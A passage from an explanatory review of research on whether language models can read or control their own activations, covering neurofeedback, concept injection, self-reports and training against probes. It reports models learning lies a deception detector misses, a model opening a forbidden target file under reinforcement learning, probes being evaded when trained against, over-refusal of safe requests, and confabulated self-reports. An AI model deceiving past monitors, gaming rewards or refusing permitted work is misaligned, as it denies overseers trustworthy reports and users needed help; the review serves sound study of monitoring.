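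Changed processing doesn't add to the diagonal excess, because a model that processed sentences differently would do so whoever wrote them, and its susceptibility would already include the effect.

### Outsiders did as well

By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readings 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own 11 points. The other three models stayed within one point of zero. An experimenter who tested only models writing for themselves might have concluded that Gemma had considerable control over its activations.

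But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readings by similar amounts, and no model's diagonal excess was significantly above zero, so there was no sign that inside information helped. Changed processing can't explain the large effects by itself either. It should have moved Gemma's and Qwen's readings even when a weak writer chose the words, but those readings didn't move when Mistral or OLMo was writing. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that learning from the text explains at least part of the large effects, even for readouts they had designed to be hard to guess.

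The compliance figures suggest that some models may have found a high-scoring sentence and repeated it, which would work without any understanding of the readout. Qwen repeated its previous sentence word for word in 28.5% of cases and Gemma in 21.6%, compared with 1.8% for Mistral and none for OLMo. However, these percentages include the sessions with random scores, and Baldelli and colleagues didn't test whether repetition explains the success.

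The test for inside information also assumes that skill and susceptibility have additive effects, and only two of the five models had any success to explain. It could therefore have missed a modest advantage from inside information.

### What remains when the words are fixed

Baldelli and colleagues tested ten models on 40 sentences for 30 turns. Within each session, the software inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on every turn. Because the model generated no text of its own, neither learning from the text nor inside information could help it move the reading. For any one sentence and set of instructions, the sessions differed only in the scores displayed.

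Three of the ten models moved their readings in the instructed direction. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest objective difference at turn 30, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points, and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4. For the other seven, the difference was at most 0.2 points in either direction. The effect appeared within a few turns and lasted in the two Qwen models, but emerged only near the end in Gemma.

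These figures are even smaller than they look beside the 24 and 11 points from free writing, because the objective difference adds up movement in both directions. A difference of 1.8 points means an average of 0.9 in each direction, so Qwen3.5-27B moved its readings about twelve times as far when it could write. The effect is also small compared with the ordinary variation between sentences. The 1st and 99th percentiles of the reference sentences are 100 points apart. If the readings follow a bell curve, that range is about 4.65 standard deviations, and 1.8 points is about 0.08.

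The effect is small, but it is better evidence of control than most of the earlier results. In Aoki and colleagues' game, a model that merely reacted to high scores as good news could have appeared to control the sentiment reading. Most of Baldelli and colleagues' directions don't represent sentiment, and a general reaction to good news should raise some readings and lower others. Because the effect remains after averaging over all 42 directions, it is harder to explain this way. Qwen3-32B, which had mixed results in the earlier game, showed no control here.

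Baldelli and colleagues don't know how the displayed numbers produce the effect. Most of the effect appeared two thirds of the way through the model, and the readouts at one third barely changed. The researchers suggest intervening on the activations to trace the path from the digits to the sentence's activations. Until someone does this, we can say that three models processed the same words slightly differently in response to real scores, but not that they did so by accessing their own activations.

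### Telling the model what the score measures

Baldelli and colleagues ran every session both with and without disclosure. In the disclosed version, they stated in the instructions that the score came from the model's activations and described the readout. For example, they might describe it as a measure of how strongly the activations about two thirds of the way through the network aligned with a direction a classifier uses to detect positive sentiment.

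With the sentence held constant, disclosure did not change the effect in the two Qwen models, but Gemma's small effect at turn 30 appeared only under disclosure. Aoki and colleagues' models had also done no better with partial disclosure.

A description wouldn't help with most of these readouts. Telling a model that its score depends on a direction among principal components 200 to 1,000, for example, doesn't tell it how to change the score. The description of a sentiment probe is more useful because it turns "make the score high" into something close to "be positive". However, only six of the 42 readouts were concept probes like this one, so the overall average is weak evidence about them. The control sessions included the same description, so the control effect excludes anything the description achieved without real scores.

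### Random scores and drifting monitors

Besides being unconnected to the activations, random scores can vary more from one to the next than real scores do. With a fixed sentence, real scores might be 52, 53 and 51, while random ones might be 7, 88 and 34. A model might respond to this variation, which would create a difference between sessions with real scores and sessions with random ones even if the model had no control over its activations.

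The objective difference removes that gap if jumpy scores have the same effect under both instructions, but Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could differ. They saw small shifts on individual readouts, some in the instructed direction and some against it, so they trust only effects that are large, last over many turns and remain after averaging. The effect they found in the Qwen models lasts and remains after averaging, but it is not large.

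Human neurofeedback studies deal with this problem by replaying another person's scores. With a language model, replaying a session's own scores would be useless because the sentence is fixed and the software involves no randomness, so the replayed session would have the same text and activations as the original. Baldelli and colleagues considered replaying scores from a session with a different sentence, but the choice of sentence would have been arbitrary. They also considered shuffling each session's own scores, which would change only their order, but decided that it would take too much computing.

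Baldelli and colleagues also tested probes trained as safety monitors, and no model learned to lower a monitor's score. But the monitors' scores on a fixed sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. They attribute this to the probes' known difficulty with text unlike their training data. Someone watching a single session could easily mistake drift this large for a change in the model or an attempt to manipulate the monitor.

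The drift also limits what these experiments can show about the effect of displaying a score, because every session displayed a number at each turn. The drift could come from the digits, the repetition or the growing length of the conversation, and comparing real with random scores can't separate these causes.

### Thinking about aquariums

The neurofeedback instructions tell a model to raise a score but usually not what to think about. Other experiments give the model an explicit instruction about a concept and no score. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a comparison condition, he told them not to think about the word.

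To find a direction for each word, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at each token of the copied sentence. When told to think about the word, all the models represented it more strongly than unrelated words, and more strongly than when told not to think about it. Most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. The difference in strength between the two instructions was usually larger in older, less capable models.

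Claude Opus 4.1 showed nearly the same pattern when the prompt said it would be rewarded for thinking about aquariums as when it was instructed to think about them. But the gap shrank or disappeared when the prompt only contained a positive or negative remark, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", and when the reward depended on what the user was thinking. So positive or negative wording near the word doesn't fully explain the gap.

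A model could do all of this without observing its own activations. Lindsey suggests that parts of the model carry information from earlier words to later ones fairly indiscriminately, which would explain why "aquariums" is still represented in the activations when the model is told not to think about it. An instruction to think about the word could mark it as worth more attention. Models probably learned this because people often ask them to talk about particular topics. The activations may therefore reflect preparation to mention aquariums, even though the prompt told the model to write only the sentence it was given. In Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it was unlikely to affect the words the model wrote.

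In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used ten concrete concepts, such as bread and denim, and 50 neutral sentences. They measured an instruction's effect as the change in the concept's reading from its level with no instruction, divided by the standard deviation across sentences. When told to think about the concept, 20 of the 25 models moved the reading by more than five standard deviations.

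When models were told not to think about a concept, the reading mostly returned to about where it would have been without any mention of the concept. The largest drop below that level was 1.45 standard deviations. When told to think about the concept at an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, most models could produce readings in the correct order. None could confine the change to a particular layer when asked.

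Six of these models also took part in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence experiment.

| Model | Rise when told to think about a concept (SD) | Fall below baseline when told not to (SD) | Objective difference with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.93 | 0.56 | within 0.2 of zero |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 8.71 | −0.01 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.27 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.35 | 0.44 | within 0.2 of zero |
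| Gemma-4-31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | within 0.2 of zero |

The two models that responded most strongly to the instruction showed no control with feedback, while the two that did show control responded only moderately to the instruction. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and Kowalski and colleagues used each model's best layer, which makes the smallest rises unreliable. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that following an instruction to think about something and learning from a score are the same ability.

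### Is it the instruction or just the word?

A prompt that tells a model to think about citrus fruits also contains the words "citrus fruits". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the words. They read activations with their Jacobian lens. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. It then ranks the words according to the current activations.

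Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top-ranked word at several layers was "orange". When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at the same point in the sentence, followed at later layers by "seven". Neither number was in the prompt or the copied sentence, so the model must have done some of the arithmetic while it was copying.

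With no instruction, the target almost never ranked first. It appeared much more often when the model was told to focus on it, and somewhat more often even when the model was told to ignore it. Psychologists call the human version of this the white bear effect, because people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

Gurnee and colleagues then added prompts that named the target without telling the model to do anything with it. For categories such as fruit and for arithmetic, a bare mention put the target at the top of the ranking in most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model "do not think about" the target did not reduce its appearance below the level of a bare mention, but describing it as irrelevant to the task reduced it well below that level. For counting the characters in a line of text, by contrast, the accuracy of the count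 in Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the request.

This is compatible with Lindsey's results from control prompts because the two experiments measured different things. Lindsey compared positive remarks with negative ones, and both could have a strong effect even if the gap between them is small. Gurnee and colleagues also counted a trial as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any position. That measure can't show whether an instruction strengthens a representation once the word already ranks first. The most likely explanation is that naming a concept produces much of the effect, and the instruction then adjusts the strength of the representation.

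A question can have a similar effect without naming the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens's top ten as the model read the passage. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared there at three places in the passage. The model used the grammatical information both times, so the question changed only whether a representation of the word "adjective" was active.

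If mentioning a concept is enough to activate it, a display that labels its readings could change them. In a line such as "Deception: 12", the word "deception" could move the deception reading more than the number does. None of these experiments tested labelled scores for this effect, but an experimenter could check by displaying the label without a number.

### Does feedback add anything to instruction?

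On present evidence, showing a model its real scores adds very little. For concepts that a prompt can name, an instruction alone moved readings by several standard deviations in most of Kowalski and colleagues' models. For the 42 readouts, most of which have no everyday name, real scores on a fixed sentence moved readings by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in the best case. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because neutral sentences vary little in how much they relate to a concept such as bread, so the standard deviation is small and any shift looks large in comparison.

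The difference also fits how the two methods work. An instruction to think about bread activates a representation that the model already has and often uses, whereas a score of 40 doesn't identify any representation, so the model would have to find the right one by trial and error within a single conversation. Gurnee and colleagues also found that instructions have a larger effect on representations their lens can read than on others. Much of what Baldelli and colleagues measured may lie in parts of the activations that a model can't adjust on request.

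Feedback made a large difference only when the model could write, mainly by showing the model which sentences scored well. So if a developer shows a readout to a model that chooses its own words, the text will probably change first, and the readings will change as a result.

Baldelli and colleagues compared the effects of real and random scores, and both groups saw numbers throughout. Their results don't show how the readings would have moved if the model had received the same instructions and repeated the same sentence without seeing any score.

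## Are self-reports still independent evidence once the model has seen its readouts?

Researchers sometimes check a probe against a model's self-reports, or the self-reports against a probe. Either check works only if the two could have disagreed. Once the model has read the probe's score in the conversation, it can answer a question about its state by repeating that score, and the report will then agree with the probe even if both are wrong.

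### Five readings and a copied answer

Suppose a probe reads the positivity of five sentences and the model rates the same sentences from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

| Sentence | Probe reading | Rating with no display | Rating that copies the display | Average of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
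| E | 80 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Correlation with the reading | | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |

Suppose a model's self-ratings don't correlate with a probe's readings when the model can't see them. A researcher should then doubt the probe, the ratings or both. If the software instead shows the model each reading before asking for a rating, and the model copies it, the correlation will be 1 even if the probe measures sentence length.

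Partial copying is harder to spot. The last column shows a model that gives equal weight to its own rating and the displayed number. It matches the display on only two of the five sentences, but the correlation is 0.91, which many researchers would take as good evidence for the probe.

A researcher could detect the copying by displaying false readings. Suppose the display shows 40, 80, 50, 20 and 60 for the five sentences while the software records the true values out of the model's view. The false numbers have a correlation of 0 with the true ones, so if the model copies them, its reports will also have a correlation of 0 with the true readings. The researcher should also take the probe reading again when the model answers, because seeing a false 80 might raise the reading.

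None of the experiments discussed here showed a model both true and false readings of a named state and checked which its self-report followed. Aoki and colleagues came closest. They showed models true, reversed and random scores and collected a separate self-report, but they never told the models that the score measured the property being reported, so the models had no particular reason to copy it. For now, the safest self-report comes from a copy of the conversation in which no reading has appeared, although the rating question can still shift the readings.

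### Putting a known state into the model

Concept injection gives researchers something to check a report against without displaying anything. The experimenter steers the model with a known direction and asks what it notices. Lindsey's procedure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* went as follows:

1. He found a direction for a word, such as "bread", in the same way as he did for "aquariums".
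2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials he added the direction, starting just before the question and continuing through the answer. On control trials he added nothing.
4. A second model judged whether the answer reported an injection and named the right concept.

An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to write about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own words.

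Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection used the layer and strength that worked best. None of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The model didn't seem to be claiming an injection just as an excuse to mention the concept, either. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing.

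Lindsey also forced a model to reply to a sentence with a single unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. When he added the direction for "bread" to the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Adding the direction during the later question didn't have this effect. The self-report therefore depended on the earlier activations but was still false, because the model had not chosen the word.

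### Detecting an injection and naming it

Lindsey counted an answer as successful only if it detected the injection and named the concept, but these may be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and correctly named the concept in 13.9%, while Llama detected 31.7% and named the concept in 12.9%. These percentages exclude garbled and off-topic answers. Neither model reported an injection on control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

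"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models could partly read the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is.

They also tested the model with the answer visible in the conversation. In the original prompt, the model replies "Ok" to the instructions before the question. They replaced "Ok" with the injected word, so a word like "Bread" appeared for no apparent reason. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correctly naming the word rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Its detection rate also rose, by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. When the word was visible but not injected, the model never claimed an injection.

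A displayed reading could have the same effect. The model may detect that something has changed and then take its description of the change from the display. Its report would depend partly on its activations, but the description would not be independent evidence for the probe's label.

Even detection may be less specific than it looks. On 29% of trials with one of the best-performing injection settings, Qwen also said it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injection into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the whole result.

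In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a setting in which a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections raised its likelihood of answering "yes" just as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so a general tendency to say "yes" explained all of the apparent detection.

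Hahami and colleagues then set a task where a bias towards "yes" wouldn't help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, though only when they injected the concept in the early layers. So the model could use information about the injection that its yes-or-no answers hadn't revealed.

Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, since the text doesn't reveal it. But they doubt that the models are monitoring their own activations. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection. Four open models often called this an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual, whether it comes from the text or from a change to their activations. A display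 of surprising readings could also seem unusual.

### What the prompt says about the intervention

Lindsey's main prompt explains that injections are possible. When he instead asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the answer was "yes" on 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the injection itself.

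vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, varied the explanation more systematically. The experiment injected "cat" into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, stopped, and then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Instead of waiting for a written answer, vgel measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

| Addition to the prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
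|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.52% |
| Explanation of how models could introspect | 0.76% | 53.1% |
| The same, but with the wrong location for the injection | 3.3% | 22.3% |
| Filler text of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% |

The explanation, which included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, made "yes" much more likely after an injection but barely changed the answer without one, so it did more than encourage the model to agree. The effect was smaller for "bread", where the explanation raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.2% to 20%. These results cover only two concepts in one model, but they show how much a report can depend on what the prompt says about the intervention.

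Disclosure also tells the model something about what is happening inside it. If a developer tells one model that its activations are being monitored for distress and doesn't tell another, the models' answers about distress may differ even if their activations were the same before the disclosure. The developer therefore can't treat that difference as a difference in distress.

### Masked introspection

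Models can also infer an intervention from its effects on their writing. If an injection garbles a model's answer to an arithmetic question, the model can reread the answer and conclude that something went wrong. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, set out to rule out such clues. The experiments altered a model's activations while it worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether its computation had changed. There were four safeguards:

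- **Sham runs:** nothing changes, so a model that always reports a change gets no credit.
- **Random changes:** these are meant to disturb the output as much as the main intervention does, to test whether the model notices anything more specific than general disruption.
- **A text-only observer:** an unaltered copy of the model reads the visible text and answers the same question.
- **Hidden context:** in one version, the original question and the model's answer disappear from the prompt before the question about the change.

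The study tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The largest comparison paired 11,216 altered runs with sham runs in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. In a smaller comparison of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B said that something had changed about nine times out of ten, with or without an intervention, so it would have looked excellent if only correct detections had been counted.

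Probes trained on the activations distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes at later layers made no errors on 48 test examples. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen to report this kind of change, and it then correctly classified 100 altered and 100 sham runs. So neither missing information nor an impossible test explains the untrained models' failure.

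Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 0.62 after a real change and 0.86 after a sham. The change may simply have disrupted the model's processing and lowered its confidence in general. Still, both this result and vgel's show that a model can answer "no" every time but reach that answer in different ways.

A denial from a model like these is therefore weak evidence against a probe that registers a change. But Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lindsey's 20%. Ferrara's models were probably much smaller than Lindsey's, and many of the interventions only zeroed, scaled or disturbed activations, so there was no concept for the model to recognise. The safeguards were also incomplete, since the random changes matched the disruption closely in only one model and the observer was the weakest of the three Ferrara had planned.

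### Training models to describe their own features

If untrained models report their internal states so unreliably, researchers can try to train them to do it better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature here is one of the many directions into which a tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's activations, each ideally with a single meaning. Another language model had already labeled each feature after reading text on which that feature was active.

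The researchers inserted a feature's direction into a question in place of a word and trained the model to answer with the label. They scored the answers on features that weren't in the training set. A separate model, the simulator, used each answer to predict where in a text the feature would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100. The last column gives scores for whole activations from ordinary text, which the models had not trained on.

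| Model giving the description | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned to the smaller model first | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Original labels | 43.3 | not available |

Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen or the 70-billion-parameter model did, which Li, Guo and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did about as well. So did the 70-billion-parameter model on new features, once its activations were aligned with those of Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, which a closely related model can have too.

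Two further tasks give mixed support. In one, models predicted how an output would change if researchers replaced some activations with those from a different sentence. Qwen predicted its own outputs exactly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama predicting Qwen's. Llama predicted its own outputs exactly 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen predicting Llama's. When researchers withheld the replacement activation, each model's accuracy on its own outputs fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points and remained higher than that of the other model, which had the activation. The models' success therefore came mostly from the text and from what they had learned about their own behaviour, not from reading the activation.

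In the other task, models predicted how removing a hint would change an answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen predicted Llama's results exactly right 33.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for Llama itself. Li, Guo and colleagues point out that each model predicted itself better than it predicted the other. That is a weaker claim than their original hypothesis that a model explains itself better than other models explain it.

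Training also changes the model that gives the description, so strictly speaking, a modified Llama was describing the original. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoided this by leaving the model's weights unchanged. They trained only a small adapter, which transforms a direction h before it enters the question. The simplest version is

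f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a fixed list as long as h. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that makes 4,097 trained numbers. In one comparison of adapters, b accounted for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the labels. Given no direction at all, b alone produces generic descriptions, so much of this improvement comes from learning what labels usually look like.

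### Can the explanations check their own labels?

If a model trained on feature labels explains a new feature in a way that matches its label, this shows that the model learned the labelling scheme, not that the label is right. Suppose the labels consistently describe fiction features as deception features. A model trained on them will also call a new fiction feature "deception", matching the incorrect label. Likewise, a model trained to report its probe scores would agree with the probe even when the probe is wrong.

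Training can still correct scattered errors. If most labels are roughly right and the mistakes follow no pattern, a model that learns the general relationship between directions and descriptions can produce descriptions more accurate than individual labels, just as a line fitted through noisy points can be closer to the truth than the points are. Researchers have to check the descriptions against something other than the labels to find out whether this has happened.

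Pepper and colleagues asked a model to write text matching each description, then measured how often that text activated the feature. In Llama-3.3-70B, a slightly larger adapter's descriptions succeeded 69.7% of the time and the original labels 50.0%. But the adapter had six different descriptions per feature, while the baseline repeated one label six times. A baseline using the original label plus five paraphrases scored 60.4%, which reduced the adapter's advantage to about nine points.

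One label, chosen as a striking example, read "The assistant should complete a code snippet" and succeeded 2% of the time. The adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", succeeded every time. Someone who graded the description against the label would have marked the better answer wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues found the same problem when they examined 100 descriptions that a judge had scored zero against the labels. They attributed only 27 of the zeros to errors by the model, and most of the rest to bad labels, inconsistent judging or features that were rarely active.

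Li, Guo and colleagues trained their simulator on labels from the same source, so it is a less independent check than it appears. Pepper and colleagues' test measures the feature's activity directly, so it can expose a bad label even if the model that wrote the label learned from thousands of other labels. But the test checks only which texts activate a feature. If a feature labelled "distress" is active whenever a text describes someone in distress, the label will pass, even if the feature has nothing to do with the model's own state.

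## What happens when readouts are used to train the model?

Training a model on probe scores has lasting effects and can make the probe unreliable for later monitoring, whereas the distortion from a model copying a displayed score into its self-report ends with the conversation.

Suppose a developer penalises replies that a deception probe scores highly. Training then favours any change to the weights that lowers the scores. The model may deceive people less, or it may go on deceiving them in replies that the probe scores as honest, so that only the reading improves. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, relate this second outcome to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A low score was informative because it usually went with honesty in the text used to build the probe, but training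 rewards a low score whether or not the reply is honest.

### A lie detector in the labelling step

Cundy and Gleave used frontier models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each has background information, a question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background directly contradicts it. In one example, a chief financial officer asks the company's AI app whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The background includes a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this, and the deceptive one says that nothing unusual happened.

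The experiment imitates a company that can afford careful labelling for only a few examples:

1. The researchers fitted a lie detector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using correct labels for 5% of the examples.
2. For the remaining examples, software chose which answer in each pair a labeller would prefer. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1.
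3. They trained the model on these preferences.
4. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how many of the trained model's answers to new questions were deceptive. It agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

The values in step 2 represent hurried labellers who prefer a pleasing lie unless an alert from the detector makes them check it. Their choices were partly random, and they preferred an undetected lie to the truth with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. The same formula gives 12% for a detected lie, although the paper states 5%.

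Three factors determined whether the model became honest: the share of lies that the detector caught, how far the model could try out answers of its own during training (exploration), and the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model (KL regularisation). GRPO allows exploration because the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With DPO, the model learns only from the pairs already in the dataset.

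| Factor | More honest result | More deceptive result |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accuracy, with GRPO | 8% of answers deceptive when the detector caught 95% of lies | 93% when it caught 57% |
| Exploration | Under 25% with DPO, at realistic detector accuracies | Over 85% with GRPO, when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies |
| KL penalty, with GRPO and a detector that caught about 68% of lies | Close to 0% with a strong penalty | About 90% with a weak one |

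The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught 91% of lies, and it made no significant difference with DPO.

The 93% figure is striking because a randomly chosen lie would not have paid. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The average lie is worth more than the 1 for a truthful answer only if t is below one third. At t = 0.57, it is worth 0.29, so the model must have learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed. GRPO makes this easier because the model gets a separate score for each answer it tries. With DPO, the share of deceptive answers stayed much closer to the share of lies that the labels favoured.

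Cundy and Gleave computed the detector's scores from the original model's activations, even for answers written by the trained model. The trained model therefore lowered its scores by changing what it wrote, not how it processed the text. Many of the lies in the 93% run scored well above honest answers but below the alarm threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

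The exact percentages probably depend on the dataset and the simulated labellers. The starting model had already learned to be fairly honest, which may have helped. Cundy and Gleave tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size.

### The path of the gradient

Cundy and Gleave's detector influenced the model only through labels. Other researchers train on the probe score itself, and then it matters how the score is used to compute the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable if no gradient passes through its score, as cited in Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (2026).

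Write y for a reply, π(y) for the probability that the model writes it, and s(y) for its probe score. In a simplified form of Fel and colleagues' equation, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

∇E[s] = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

Here E means the average over replies, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that most quickly increases whatever follows it. The first part treats each finished reply's score as fixed and changes how often the model writes such replies. The second part changes the score of the same reply by changing the activations from which the score is computed.

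In the three-number example, the score is s = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₃, and the gloomy sentence with activations (2, 5, −2) scores −0.4. Suppose training rewards positivity. If the gradient passes through the score, it pushes the activations along the probe's direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding that vector once changes the activations to (2.6, 5, −1.2) and raises the score to 0.6, although the sentence stays the same. If researchers block the gradient through the score, training can still make the gloomy sentence rarer and cheerful ones more common, but the gradient no longer directly pushes the gloomy sentence's activations toward a higher score.

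Fel and colleagues compared these options in an arithmetic game. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it was given only a range containing the target. A file contained the exact target, and the model was instructed not to open it. The model could also succeed honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

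The researchers then subtracted a probe score for forbidden actions from the reward. The model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly, whether or not the gradient passed through the score. Using a random direction instead of the probe didn't help. On chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, the share of attempts in which it opened a forbidden file also fell, from 30% to at most 0.4%.

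The difference appeared when they reused the original probe as a monitor. They ran the trained models on a fixed set of texts from the untrained model, so any change came from the activations. The probe's accuracy, averaged over forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, when the gradient had passed through the score, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 when it hadn't. "Largely reliable" is a fair description of the second result, although the error rate rose from 2% to at least 10%. Probes refitted to the trained models reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

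Training can therefore produce both outcomes at once. When the gradient passed through the score, the model's behaviour improved as intended and the original probe stopped working.

### Training against a probe that keeps up

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) took two models that readily answered harmful requests and trained them by passing the gradient through harmfulness probes. When the probes stayed frozen, the activations moved to the side of the boundary that the probes classified as harmless, but the answers remained harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, the answers became much less harmful. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. New probes fitted after training detected harmfulness about as well as probes fitted to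 the original model.

Fel and colleagues repeated this experiment and compared it with a method that used the score only as a reward and read it from a frozen copy of the original model. The model could then improve its score only by changing its text, as in Prasad and colleagues' attempt to reduce false claims. The frozen-copy reward reduced both models' harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Libon and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.16 and 0.19. The original probe's AUROC was 0.87 before training and 0.84 to 0.85 after training with the frozen copy, but it fell to 0.64 and 0.52 with Libon and colleagues' method.

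Models trained with the frozen copy refused more safe requests (14% to 20%) than models trained with Libon and colleagues' method (2% to 10%). With longer training, the frozen-copy models produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. Goodhart's law still applies to the text, because freezing the copy protects the link between activations and score but doesn't stop useless replies from scoring well.

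Wehner and Fritz found a similar pattern in an earlier study of toxic language, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025). Toxicity remained detectable when probe scores influenced only which replies the model learned to prefer, but the model partly evaded the probe when they added its score directly to the training objective.

Prasad and colleagues' full system made false claims 58% less often than the original model, but only part of this reduction came from training. They attribute 10 of the 58 percentage points to the model making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 to inserting its corrections into the text as it wrote, which discouraged further errors, and 13 to the corrections themselves. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The reward probes still worked well enough on the trained model's activations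 to help choose the best of several corrections.

### How a direction can rotate without losing the information

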